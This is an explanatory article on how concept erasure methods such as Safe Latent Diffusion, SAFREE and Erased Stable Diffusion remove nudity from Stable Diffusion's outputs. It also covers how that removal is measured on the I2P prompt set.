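# Concept erasure in text-to-image diffusion models, and how the removal of nudity is evaluated

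## How a text-to-image model makes an image, and what erasing a concept means

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Concept erasure means changing a trained model, or steering it while it runs, so that it stops depicting a chosen concept, called the target concept. The target is usually nudity or one artist's style, though researchers have also erased celebrities and whole classes of objects, such as churches and parachutes. Since the model has to draw something instead, many methods specify an anchor concept, which may be a broader or generic category (such as "sky" in place of "airplane") or an empty prompt. Experiments then compare the original model with the erased model.

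The original model is most often Stable Diffusion 1.4, which the CompVis group at LMU Munich released in August 2022 together with its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download those weights, run them and alter them. People still download the early versions. The page for CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists about 69,000 downloads in a single month for v1-1 alone, the oldest of them.

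### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed this design to save computation. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest of them took 150 to 1,000 GPU-days. Most of the bits in a digital image encode detail that nobody notices, so Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image and restores it. They then ran the diffusion process on the compressed version, called the latent. In Stable Diffusion, the encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight and produces four channels. A 512 by 512 colour image, which is 786,432 numbers, becomes a latent of 16,384 numbers.

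The model uses three networks to generate an image. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Version 1 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. A second network, the U-Net, denoises the latent. The decoder half of the autoencoder then converts the finished latent into pixels.

The U-Net learns from a simple exercise. Take the latent of a training image, pick a step number $t$ at random, and mix in a matching amount of random noise $\epsilon$ to get a noisy latent $z_t$. Give the U-Net $z_t$, $t$ and the encoded caption $c$, and let it estimate the noise. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the squared error of this noise prediction small on average:

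$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise. The U-Net predicts the noise, and the sampling procedure subtracts a small part of that prediction. This repeats for 50 steps in CompVis' own evaluation. The process takes many steps because predicting all the noise at once, from an input with almost no image in it, is too hard. The early steps set the rough layout and the later ones fill in detail, so a portrait begins as an outline that could be anyone and later becomes a particular face.

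Researchers can observe that the noise prediction changes when certain words are in the prompt, and much of concept erasure consists of manipulating that difference. They work this way because the training objective has no term for nudity or Van Gogh, and the weights contain no list of concepts from which an entry could be deleted.

Stable Diffusion already exploits the difference for another purpose. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced a way to make images follow their prompts more closely. During training, the developers blank out the caption some of the time (10% in version 1.4), so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. At each generation step the U-Net then makes both predictions, and the sampler exaggerates the gap between them:

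$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right]$$

The number $\alpha$ is the guidance scale. At 1 the formula returns the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and above 1 it goes past that prediction, further from the one without the prompt. CompVis' example code uses 7.5. If the prediction for one entry of the latent is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the guided value is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as $(1+w)$ times the prediction with the prompt minus $w$ times the one without, so their $w$ is $\alpha - 1$. Stronger guidance makes individual images fit the prompt better but reduces the variety among them.

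The bracketed term estimates what the prompt adds to the picture at this step. To erase nudity, one can compute the same term for the word "nudity" and subtract it. Safe Latent Diffusion does a version of this while the image forms, whereas Erased Stable Diffusion trains the model's weights to do so.

### How the words reach the image

*Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes two routes by which outside information enters the U-Net. The step number enters by simple addition inside the convolutional blocks, and the text enters through cross-attention layers. Rombach and colleagues define such a layer as

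$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

with $Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t)$, $K = W_K\,\tau(y)$ and $V = W_V\,\tau(y)$. Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the U-Net's intermediate representation of the noisy image, $\tau(y)$ is the encoded prompt, $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the three $W$ matrices are learned weights.

The layer computes a query for each location in the image, and a key and a value for each token in the prompt. It compares each query with all the keys, and a softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. Each location then receives a weighted average of the values. If the prompt is "a dog on a red sofa", locations where the dog is forming put most of their weight on "dog", so they mainly receive that token's value. Plotting the weights for one token gives an attention map, a heat map of where that token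 influences the image.

Text enters the U-Net through the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, so several erasure methods change little else. But a concept can also appear in an image when the prompt doesn't name it. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar pictures of a car, one from a prompt that contained "car" and one from a prompt that did not. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt named it. Self-attention, in which locations in the image exchange information with each other, contributed to the car's features in both. An edit confined to the text pathway can therefore work well on an artist whom users must name to imitate, but miss some cases of a concept like nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

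### Why Stable Diffusion draws nudity, sometimes unasked

The training images came from LAION-5B, a collection that Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) assembled from the public web. They collected images with alt-text (the description that a web page attaches to a picture), used CLIP to score how well each image matched its text, and discarded the poor matches. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text. Because the filter tested whether the text matched the picture, it let through nude images with accurate captions.

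The team built a separate classifier for sexual content. It flagged 3% of the images, or roughly 175 million if that share holds for the whole collection. They tagged these images but left them in, so that researchers could study them and users could decide for themselves. They also advised against using the collection for deployed systems without carefully investigating the resulting models. CompVis nevertheless trained version 1 on the English part, and then on subsets of it chosen for resolution and visual appeal, without excluding the tagged images. CompVis acknowledged in the model card that LAION-5B "contains adult material" and is unfit for products without further safety mechanisms.

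This explains why the model can draw nudity on request. It can also do so when given an innocent phrase, because English-language web pages tend to put some such phrases next to explicit images. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues tested this in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) with an ambiguous prompt, the adjective for a country followed by "body". An ordinary image search for such a phrase might return comparison charts or lightly dressed people. They generated 100 images for each of 50 countries and counted the explicit nudes automatically. The average was 35%, and the figure for Japan was over 75%. The training data had a similar slant. Of the 100 LAION images closest to "Japanese body", 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries.

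In 2024, after the discovery of links to suspected child sexual abuse material in the collection, LAION released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that 2,236 links were removed. LAION checked links against lists of known illegal content and did not try to remove nudity in general. The revision came two years after the version 1.4 weights were released.

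### What retraining on filtered data achieved

The straightforward remedy is to remove the explicit images from the training data and train the model again. The company Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0. According to its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the developers trained the model from scratch on LAION-5B images filtered with LAION's own classifier. They used a threshold of 0.1, which they describe as conservative, so even a fairly low explicitness score was enough to exclude an image.

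Gandikota and colleagues then tested both generations on I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts from real users that tend to produce inappropriate images. Version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, about 17%, and version 2.0 produced 417, about 9%. Complete retraining on censored data therefore reduced the number of such images by a little under half. They describe the filter for version 2.1 as even less aggressive.

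That halving may not be due to the filter alone, because version 2.0 also has a different text encoder (OpenCLIP ViT-H in place of CLIP ViT-L/14) and a different training schedule, and either could change how often an I2P prompt produces a nude image. These differences also make it hard to tell whether filtering made the model worse, as some have complained. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) state in *MACE* that version 2.0 draws ordinary content less well than its predecessors. Gandikota and colleagues more cautiously report that users blame the removal of explicit images and other subjects for the decline, and add that because retraining is expensive, it is hard to establish which change in the data had which effect.

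Both papers give 150,000 GPU-hours for the retraining, but this figure seems to belong to the earlier model. Gandikota and colleagues take it from the version 1.4 card, where CompVis lists it as the compute used to train version 1. In the version 2 card, Stability AI gives 200,000 hours on A100 processors, but the heading still reads "Stable Diffusion v1", so it is not certain that this figure is for version 2. On the 256 processors the card also lists, 200,000 hours is about a month of continuous running. The main practical argument for editing a finished model is that it avoids repeating this training each time someone discovers another unwanted concept.

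Nudity surely survived the filter partly because classifiers miss things. Schuhmann and colleagues had warned that their tools were likely to miss some harmful images and flag some harmless ones. Dataset builders have since become more thorough. For *MONET* (2026), an open collection of 118.6 million images after safety filtering, the team ran three detectors and dropped any image that at least one of them flagged, which removed 1.19 million. They then inspected by hand the 100 nearest neighbours of a few known explicit images and found nothing more, but they concede that no filtering pipeline can guarantee perfect coverage. A model may also be able to piece together a nude from swimwear, paintings and anatomy without having seen many explicit photographs, in which case better detectors would not solve the problem. Comparing versions 1.4 and 2.0 cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

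### Where one can intervene, and who can undo it

Training data is one of four places to act. The others are the finished weights, the generation process and the output.

An output filter is a classifier that inspects each finished image and withholds those it flags. Stable Diffusion came with one, called a "safety checker". Such a filter works as long as a company keeps the model on its own servers and users see only the results. Once the code and weights are public, anyone who runs the model can delete the filter. Schramowski and colleagues used lexica.art, a public image site, to try prompts whose images the checker was known to withhold, and they got the images, apparently without any restriction.

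Guidance during generation adds a term to the noise prediction at each step, which steers the image away from the target concept without changing the model's weights. It requires no training and is easy to adjust. But it is also easy for users to remove, because it is part of the program that calls the model, and they control that program.

Concept erasure in the narrow sense means changing the model's weights, either by further training or by a closed-form edit, which computes the new weights directly from a formula. This leaves no separate component to switch off. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further on whatever images they like, so Gandikota and colleagues go too far when they claim that users cannot circumvent the erasure even with full access to the weights. Differently worded prompts may also bring the target back, and much of the later testing examines whether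 they do.

Filtered training data has the same weakness. When users protested that Stable Diffusion 2.0 lacked nudes, Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, replied that they could fine-tune the model with explicit content themselves, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*. He also said that no critic had explained why anyone should publish a model trained on both explicit content and images of children. This second argument concerns what a developer releases by default, and it holds even if a determined user can undo the protection.

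Erasure can help a developer who has yet to release a model, or a service that wants to avoid sending users nudes they didn't ask for. It does not change the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 already in circulation, so anyone who wants the original model can still use it. The experiments use that old public model because it is convenient to study, but the methods are mostly intended for future models.

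### What counts as success

Lu and colleagues set three requirements for erasure, and much of the field's vocabulary fits them. Efficacy means that a prompt naming the target produces a natural-looking image without it, for instance one showing the anchor concept. Generality means that synonyms and other wordings do not produce the target either. Specificity means that the erased model's images for unrelated prompts stay close to the original model's.

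These requirements conflict. A model that produced a grey rectangle for every prompt would never draw a nude, but it would be useless, so a measure of removal means little without a measure of the damage to other images. Lu and colleagues give a subtler example, in which erasing the actor Paul Walker should not affect how the model draws everyone else called Paul.

The scheme doesn't fit nudity well. Generality, as defined, covers synonyms, but the harder cases are prompts that contain no word for nudity. Specificity covers only unrelated prompts, so it is unclear what the model should draw after erasure when a prompt asks for one of the many related subjects, such as swimwear, breastfeeding, classical sculpture or medical illustration.

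The standard test approximates this with a few numbers. Researchers generate one image for each I2P prompt and count exposed body parts with NudeNet, a detector that labels body parts. The original model's count, 796 in the run above, is the baseline. The erasure proportion is the share of the original model's unsafe images that no longer appear, so replacing version 1.4 with 2.0 scores about 48%. To measure side effects, researchers also generate images from COCO captions, which describe everyday photographs. FID measures how far the generated images as a group are from real ones, so a lower score is better. The CLIP score rises as each image matches its caption more closely. In Gandikota and colleagues' run on 30,000 captions, the original model had an FID of 14.50 and a CLIP score of 0.1592.

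## Safe Latent Diffusion: steering away from nudity while the image is made

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) keeps the original model's weights and changes only the calculation at each generation step. A model trained on unfiltered web images has learned what nudity and violence look like, and Schramowski and colleagues use what it has learned to steer the image away from them. The method needs only a text description of what to avoid, with no extra classifier.

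By default, Safe Latent Diffusion steers images away from a list of twenty terms, including "sexual", "nudity", "blood", "theft" and "vandalism". The idea for the list came from the content policies of commercial image generators, and users can shorten or extend the list.

### One step with three noise predictions

To the two noise predictions of classifier-free guidance, $\epsilon_\varnothing$ without a prompt and $\epsilon_p$ with the user's, SLD adds a third, $\epsilon_S$, which the U-Net makes from the same noisy latent and the unsafe text. The sampler then subtracts a safety term $\gamma$ from what the user's prompt contributes:

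$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + \alpha\left[(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing) - \gamma\right], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The bracket $(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing)$ is the direction in which the unsafe text would push the image. The factor $\mu$ determines how much of it to subtract, separately for each of the latent's 16,384 entries:

$$\mu = \begin{cases}\min(1,\; s_S\,|\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S|) & \text{where } \epsilon_p - \epsilon_S < \lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

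Here $\lambda$ is the threshold and $s_S$ the safety guidance scale. The published formula has "max" where this one has "min", but that must be a misprint, because Schramowski and colleagues say they clip the factor to avoid image artefacts, and the code in MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a port of the method, caps it at 1. Because of the cap, a very large $s_S$ does no harm and only brings more entries up to the full correction.

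In the earlier example, the prediction for one entry was 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, and ordinary guidance at $\alpha = 7.5$ turned it into 0.95. Suppose the prediction with the unsafe text is 0.35, with $\lambda = 0.01$ and $s_S = 1000$. The difference $\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S$ is −0.05, which is below the threshold $\lambda$, and 1000 × 0.05 = 50 exceeds the cap of 1, so $\mu = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.15$. The guided value becomes 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.15) = −0.175, which is below the prediction without a prompt, whereas ordinary guidance gave a value above it.

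Schramowski and colleagues describe the threshold as picking out the entries in which the prompt would lead towards the unsafe concept, but the formula does this only roughly. If the signs of all three predictions in the example are reversed, the difference becomes +0.05 and the entry gets no correction, even though the prompt leads towards the unsafe concept just as before. With a higher threshold, more entries are corrected and this asymmetry matters less.

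Two further parameters control timing. During a warm-up of $\delta$ steps the sampler computes the safety term but does not apply it, so that the rough layout can form as the user's prompt dictates. Momentum then strengthens the correction where it keeps pointing the same way:

$$\gamma_t = \mu\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing) + s_m \nu_t, \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \beta_m \nu_t + (1-\beta_m)\,\gamma_t$$

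The running average $\nu$ starts at zero and builds up even during the warm-up, which helps with unsafe content that has already taken shape by the time the warm-up ends. If the first part of $\gamma_t$ stays at a constant value $g$, $\gamma_t$ settles at $g/(1-s_m)$. A momentum scale $s_m$ of 0.5 therefore eventually doubles the guidance, and $\beta_m$ affects only how quickly this happens.

### From Weak to Max

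Since a professional artist and a four-year-old need different protection, Schramowski and colleagues propose four settings.

| Setting | Warm-up $\delta$ | Scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum scale $s_m$ | $\beta_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

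The Weak setting may remove nudity from plainly pornographic images but leave it in something like an oil painting. Medium tends to produce a bikini, and the two stronger settings add progressively more clothing, up to a dress. Max goes outside the ranges its designers recommend, which are a threshold of at most 0.03, a scale of at most 3000 and at least five warm-up steps. They offer it for sensitive uses, such as applications for children, and advise also keeping the output filter on.

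### How it differs from a negative prompt

Most programs that run Stable Diffusion already have a simpler tool for the same purpose. A user can enter a negative prompt, a second text that lists unwanted things, and the sampler puts its noise prediction where the prediction without a prompt would normally go. With the unsafe text as the negative prompt, the formula becomes

$$\epsilon_S + \alpha(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S)$$

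SLD is nearly the same as a negative prompt if $\mu$ is 1 everywhere and there is no momentum, because $\epsilon_\varnothing$ then cancels inside the brackets and leaves $\epsilon_\varnothing + \alpha(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S)$. Max comes close to this case because two noise predictions seldom differ by as much as 1, so almost every entry passes Max's threshold, and Max's scale brings almost all of them to the cap. Schramowski and colleagues found that Max often changes images about as much as a negative prompt does. Where Max removes more, the extra push from momentum is probably the reason.

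SLD and negative prompting differ mainly at SLD's milder settings. A negative prompt acts on every entry from the first step, and the image always departs a long way from the original. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024), which traces the effect through cross-attention maps, cautions that a negative prompt applied too early may distort the image's structure, and proposes introducing it midway through generation. SLD's warm-up serves the same purpose. SLD also leaves the negative prompt free for unrelated uses, such as avoiding blurry hands.

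### The test on I2P

Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images for each I2P prompt, using the same twenty-term list throughout. They counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it. The first, Q16, is based on CLIP and was trained on images that people in the United States had rated on a scale from immoral to praiseworthy. Those images include hardly any explicit nudity, so the researchers added a second classifier, NudeNet, but used it only to detect exposed genitalia. An image with bare breasts therefore counts as inappropriate only if Q16 flags it.

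| Method | Flagged, all I2P prompts | Flagged, sexual category |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Negative prompt | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| SLD Weak | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| SLD Medium | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SLD Strong | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| SLD Max | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The Max setting removed over three quarters of the flagged images overall and 83% in the sexual category. Schramowski and colleagues' conclusion that negative prompting mitigates less well than SLD holds only for the Strong and Max settings. The negative prompt clearly beat Weak and was slightly ahead of Medium on both measures. SLD's advantage at Weak and Medium is that it changes the image less.

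Q16 often flags harmless pictures. Schramowski and colleagues put its false positive rate at roughly the level that Max reached, though this is partly an assumption. If they are right, and if the classifiers miss nothing, the true overall share would be about 33% for the original model, 10% for the negative prompt and close to zero for Max. With so many false positives, the test cannot distinguish a method that removes everything from one that leaves a few percent.

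Averages also don't show what an unlucky user might see. Schramowski and colleagues estimated the share of inappropriate images in the worst batch of ten images across a draw of 25 prompts. It was 96% for the original model and 60% at Max. For sexual prompts alone, it was 91% and 36%. These figures are best read as upper estimates, because false positives inflate a maximum more than an average.

They also ran Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was retrained on filtered images. Without guidance, it scored 0.40 overall, no better than version 1.4, and 0.29 in the sexual category. The Max setting lowered the sexual score to 0.05, compared with 0.06 for version 1.4 with the same setting. On this test, steering the unfiltered model reduced sexual content far more than filtering its training data did, and doing both lowered the score by only another 0.01. SLD can steer away only from what the model can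 represent, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate material from training data.

### Nudes by country, and the quality of the images

For the "[country] body" prompts, guidance at the Strong setting also cut the average share of explicit nudes across 50 countries from 35% to 9.25%, and the share for Japan from over 75% to 12%. The bias also shrank but did not disappear. The rank correlation between the figures with and without guidance was 0.52, so countries with many nudes before still tended to have more than others afterwards. Version 2.0 averaged 12% without guidance and 6% with it, so here filtering the training data did make a large difference.

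Schramowski and colleagues assessed image quality mainly through a user study, because automatic scores do not always agree with people's preferences. One such score, FID, got worse, from 14.43 to 18.76 at Max. For the study, they generated ten images for each prompt in DrawBench, a general set of test prompts, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare each guided image with its unguided counterpart. Three workers judged each pair. Between 62% and 64% of the judgements rated the guided image as equal or better in quality, and between 59% and 61% rated it as matching the prompt equally well or better.

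Schramowski and colleagues read this as a slight preference for SLD, but "equal or better" includes workers who had no preference. If the two sets of images were equally good, with 27% of workers indifferent and the rest split evenly, the expected figure would be about 64%. The breakdown by answer is better evidence, since it shows workers moving from indifference towards the guided images as the guidance got stronger. The researchers suspect that the guidance made the pictures more cheerful, for instance by adding happy pets. Even if people like this effect, it changes images that had nothing wrong with them. The study supports the more modest conclusion that ordinary users would not find the guided images noticeably worse.

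### Later methods that need no training

*Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023), by much of the same team, tested mitigation during generation on a range of other models. Other groups also left the weights unchanged but looked for a more selective way to intervene.

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) edits the encoded prompt. It encodes several phrases for the target concept as vectors and treats the space they span as the unsafe region. To find which tokens bring a prompt closer to this region, it leaves out one token at a time, averages the remaining vectors and measures how far the average lies from the region. A token counts as a trigger if leaving it out puts the prompt more than 1% further away than leaving out the others does on average.

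Deleting the trigger tokens would disrupt the sentence, so SAFREE replaces their vectors with a projection:

$$p_{\text{proj}} = P_{\mathcal{I}}\,(I - P_{\mathcal{C}})\,p$$

The matrix $I - P_{\mathcal{C}}$ removes the part of each vector $p$ that lies in the unsafe region. The matrix $P_{\mathcal{I}}$ then projects the result back onto the space spanned by shortened versions of the prompt, so that the U-Net's input resembles an ordinary prompt. This may restore a little of what the first matrix removed. The method changes only trigger tokens, so a prompt without any stays the same.

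SAFREE also adapts how long it uses the edited prompt. The cutoff is 10 times the sigmoid (an S-shaped function with values from 0 to 1) of the distance between the original and projected prompts. With cosine distance, this formula can only give cutoffs from 5 to 9, so it allows limited flexibility. The last component compares the image features under both prompts. It weakens low-frequency features, which carry overall structure and colour, where the edited prompt has made them stronger.

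Most of the benefit seems to come from finding the right tokens. On P4D, a red-team prompt set, the original model produced nudity for 98.7% of the prompts. Blanking out the trigger tokens alone reduced this to 43.0%, and the complete method reduced it to 38.4%. On a second red-team set, MMA-Diffusion, the rate was lower with blanking alone (51.2%) than with the complete method (58.5%), but blanking lowered image quality somewhat. Yoon and colleagues measured 9.85 seconds per image for SAFREE and 9.82 for SLD at Max, about 45% longer than the 6.78 seconds for a model with edited weights.

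Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, object to editing single tokens. The text encoder has self-attention of its own, which spreads the meaning of one word over the vectors of all the others, so the target concept may survive in tokens that look harmless. Their method therefore shifts the whole encoded prompt $e$, before generation starts:

$$e' = e - \hat{\rho}\,(e_S - e_\varnothing)$$

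The bracket is the difference between the encoded target concept and an encoded empty prompt. The same kind of arithmetic puts the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", near "queen". $\hat{\rho}$ estimates how strongly the concept is present. It depends on the cosine similarity between the prompt and the bracketed direction, and rises from about 0.12 to 0.88 as the similarity goes from 0.04 below a chosen threshold to 0.04 above it. Below the threshold, the method leaves the prompt unchanged. To erase several concepts, it encodes them together as one comma-separated text, because subtracting "gull" and "sparrow" separately would remove "bird" twice.

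A clean prompt can still produce the target concept, because the U-Net has learned which things usually appear together. Semantic Surgery handles this with an optional second pass. A detector inspects the finished image, and if it finds the target concept, the method repeats the subtraction with that concept included and generates the image again. With this loop, Xiong and colleagues report one exposed body part on all of I2P, against 751 for the original model and 149 for SLD. In their test on everyday objects, they used an independent detector for the final scoring to avoid bias. This precaution matters just as much for nudity, because a method that regenerates whatever a detector flags will score well with that detector.

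Example-based spatial guidance changes the noise prediction, as SLD does, and is the most similar to SLD of the three methods. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) argue that one long list of harms gives an imprecise guidance direction, which is too weak to remove the content at low strength and damages harmless parts of the image at high strength. They divide each concept into families, such as naked bodies and sexual acts, and pair each family with a safe anchor concept, such as a clothed person.

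At each step the method compares the direction of the user's prompt with that of the unsafe concept. Once their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, guidance switches on and stays on. Cross-attention maps then locate each family in the image, with the help of both keywords and example pictures, and each location goes to the family that matches it best. For every family $f$, with its mask $M_f$, the sampler adds

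$$s\,M_f\,(\epsilon_{\text{safe},f} - \epsilon_{\text{harm},f})$$

to the guided noise prediction, where $s$ sets the strength. SLD only pushes away from the unsafe text and leaves it to the model what to draw instead. This formula also pulls towards clothing, and only where the mask is active.

Kil and colleagues tested the method with parts removed, using a vision-language model to judge the images for 60 prompts from each I2P category. The full method produced acceptable images for 73.6% of the prompts on average. Replacing the families with one pooled direction lowered this to 67.6%, and applying guidance at every step lowered it to 63.8%. In the sexual category, however, all three versions reached 98.3%. The families and the timing evidently help with vaguer concepts such as hate and self-harm, while the safe counterpart and the masks may be enough for nudity. The method also requires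 more preparation, since each new concept needs its own examples and some calibration.

### Whoever runs the code decides

The main limitation of SLD, which all these methods share, is that whoever runs the program can leave the guidance out. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* documents the most widely available version of SLD, in which users can turn off the safety guidance and edit the list of unsafe terms. Hugging Face has since deprecated this version and no longer tests it.

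An operator can use the same control to suppress more content than users know about. Schramowski and colleagues recognise that techniques like theirs could be used for censorship, and they urge anyone who deploys SLD to disclose which content it suppresses.

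## Erased Stable Diffusion: fine-tuning the model against its own prediction

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) moves the subtraction that Safe Latent Diffusion performs during generation into the model's weights. Gandikota and colleagues fine-tune the U-Net until its noise prediction for the word "nudity" points away from nudity. The result is an ordinary set of weights, and the model runs at its original speed. The developer supplies only a word or phrase for the target concept, without training images or an anchor concept.

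### From a probability to a training target

Let $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ be the probability that the original model generates the image $x$, and $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ the probability, according to the same model, that this image matches the concept $c$. Gandikota and colleagues want a new model that generates images with probability

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

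The better an image matches the concept, the larger the denominator and the rarer the image becomes. The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength of this effect. Suppose the original model generates two images equally often, and one matches "nudity" with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.01. At $\eta = 1$, the new model should generate the second image 90 times as often as the first. At $\eta = 3$, the ratio is $90^3$, or 729,000.

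Stable Diffusion does not output such probabilities, only noise predictions, so the formula needs translating. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

$$\log P_\theta(x) = \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta \log P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x) + \text{constant}$$

Bayes' rule then replaces the probability of the concept given the image with quantities that the model can estimate:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid c)\,P(c)}{P(x)}$$

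The next step is to take the gradient with respect to the image. The constant and $P(c)$ do not depend on the image, so they drop out:

$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\left[\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\right]$$

Each of these gradients is called a score, and it gives the direction in which to change an image to make it more probable. Tweedie's formula, a result from statistics, links scores to denoising. The ideal noise prediction at a given step equals the score of the noisy image times a negative number that depends only on the noise level. Every term has the same factor, so it cancels and leaves

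$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\right]$$

This is classifier-free guidance in reverse: it subtracts a multiple of the bracket instead of adding one.

The derivation is loose in two places. The first formula concerns finished images, but the U-Net works on noisy ones, and adding noise to a reweighted distribution gives a slightly different result from reweighting a noisy one. The left-hand side also describes images generated without a prompt, but ESD uses the result as the target for the prediction with the prompt "nudity". When a user asks for nudity, the erased model should therefore draw roughly what the original would draw with an empty prompt while steering away from nudity. The derivation doesn't cover a prompt like "a day at the beach", where the result depends on how far the effect of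 changing the weights spreads beyond the prompt "nudity".

### A thousand updates and no photographs

ESD uses two copies of the U-Net. One, the teacher, keeps the original weights $\theta^*$ throughout. The other starts from the same weights, and training changes them. The training loss, as Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write it out, is a squared error:

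$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\text{target}} \rVert_2^2\right]$$

One update works like this:

1. The trained copy starts from random noise with the prompt "nudity" and denoises it part of the way, to some step $t$.
2. The frozen teacher makes two noise predictions for this unfinished latent, one with "nudity" and one without a prompt. The formula above combines them into the target.
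3. The trained copy makes its own prediction for the same latent with "nudity".
4. The optimiser adjusts the trained copy's weights a little to bring this prediction closer to the target.

Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times, with one latent per update and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

The teacher is frozen, so the target for any given latent stays fixed. The latents change during training because the trained copy generates them. Early on, they contain half-formed nudes. Later, they contain whatever the partly erased model draws in response to the word, so the updates are always based on the model's current behaviour.

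A variant of the method can erase a single artwork. It replaces step 1 with adding noise to the real picture. In Gandikota and colleagues' example, it removed *The Starry Night* with little effect on Van Gogh's style in general.

### What the target does to an image

Suppose that, for one entry of the latent, the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "nudity". The concept then contributes 0.3. The training target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 at strength 1 and 0.2 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.7 at strength 3.

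When a user later enters "nudity", the sampler applies ordinary guidance on top of the new prediction. If training reaches the target exactly and the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.2, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives these values:

| Model | Prediction with "nudity" | Calculation | Guided value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 | 2.45 |
| Erased, $\eta = 1$ | −0.1 | 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) | −2.05 |
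| Erased, $\eta = 3$ | −0.7 | 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.9) | −6.55 |

At strength 1, the word "nudity" pushes the image away from nudity as hard as it used to push towards it. The erasure strength is multiplied by the guidance scale, so at strength 3 and a guidance scale of 7.5, the word pushes the image away by 22.5 times the concept's contribution. Kim and colleagues see this as a drawback, because guidance may then dominate the erased model's images.

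*All but One* (Hong, Lee and Woo, 2023) points out that the same weights produce both predictions, so training the one with a prompt also changes the one without, which the example kept at 0.2. If that prediction drifted to 0.1, the guided value at strength 1 would be 0.1 + 7.5 × (−0.2) = −1.4 instead of −2.05. The larger problem is that the sampler uses the prediction without a prompt for every image, whatever the user asks for, and ESD's loss has no term to keep it from changing.

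Hong and colleagues add such a term to their method. To measure how much each method changes unrelated pictures, they generated 1,000 images of random objects from the same starting noise and compared their structure with the original model's images, on a scale where 1 means identical. ESD scored 0.231 and their method 0.762. But their method removed far less nudity. Its NudeNet score was 0.33, compared with 0.04 for ESD and 0.69 for the original model. The two methods differ in other ways, but Hong and colleagues also found that tightening the constraint within their own method weakened the erasure. ESD is therefore probably effective partly because its training doesn't limit changes to unrelated images.

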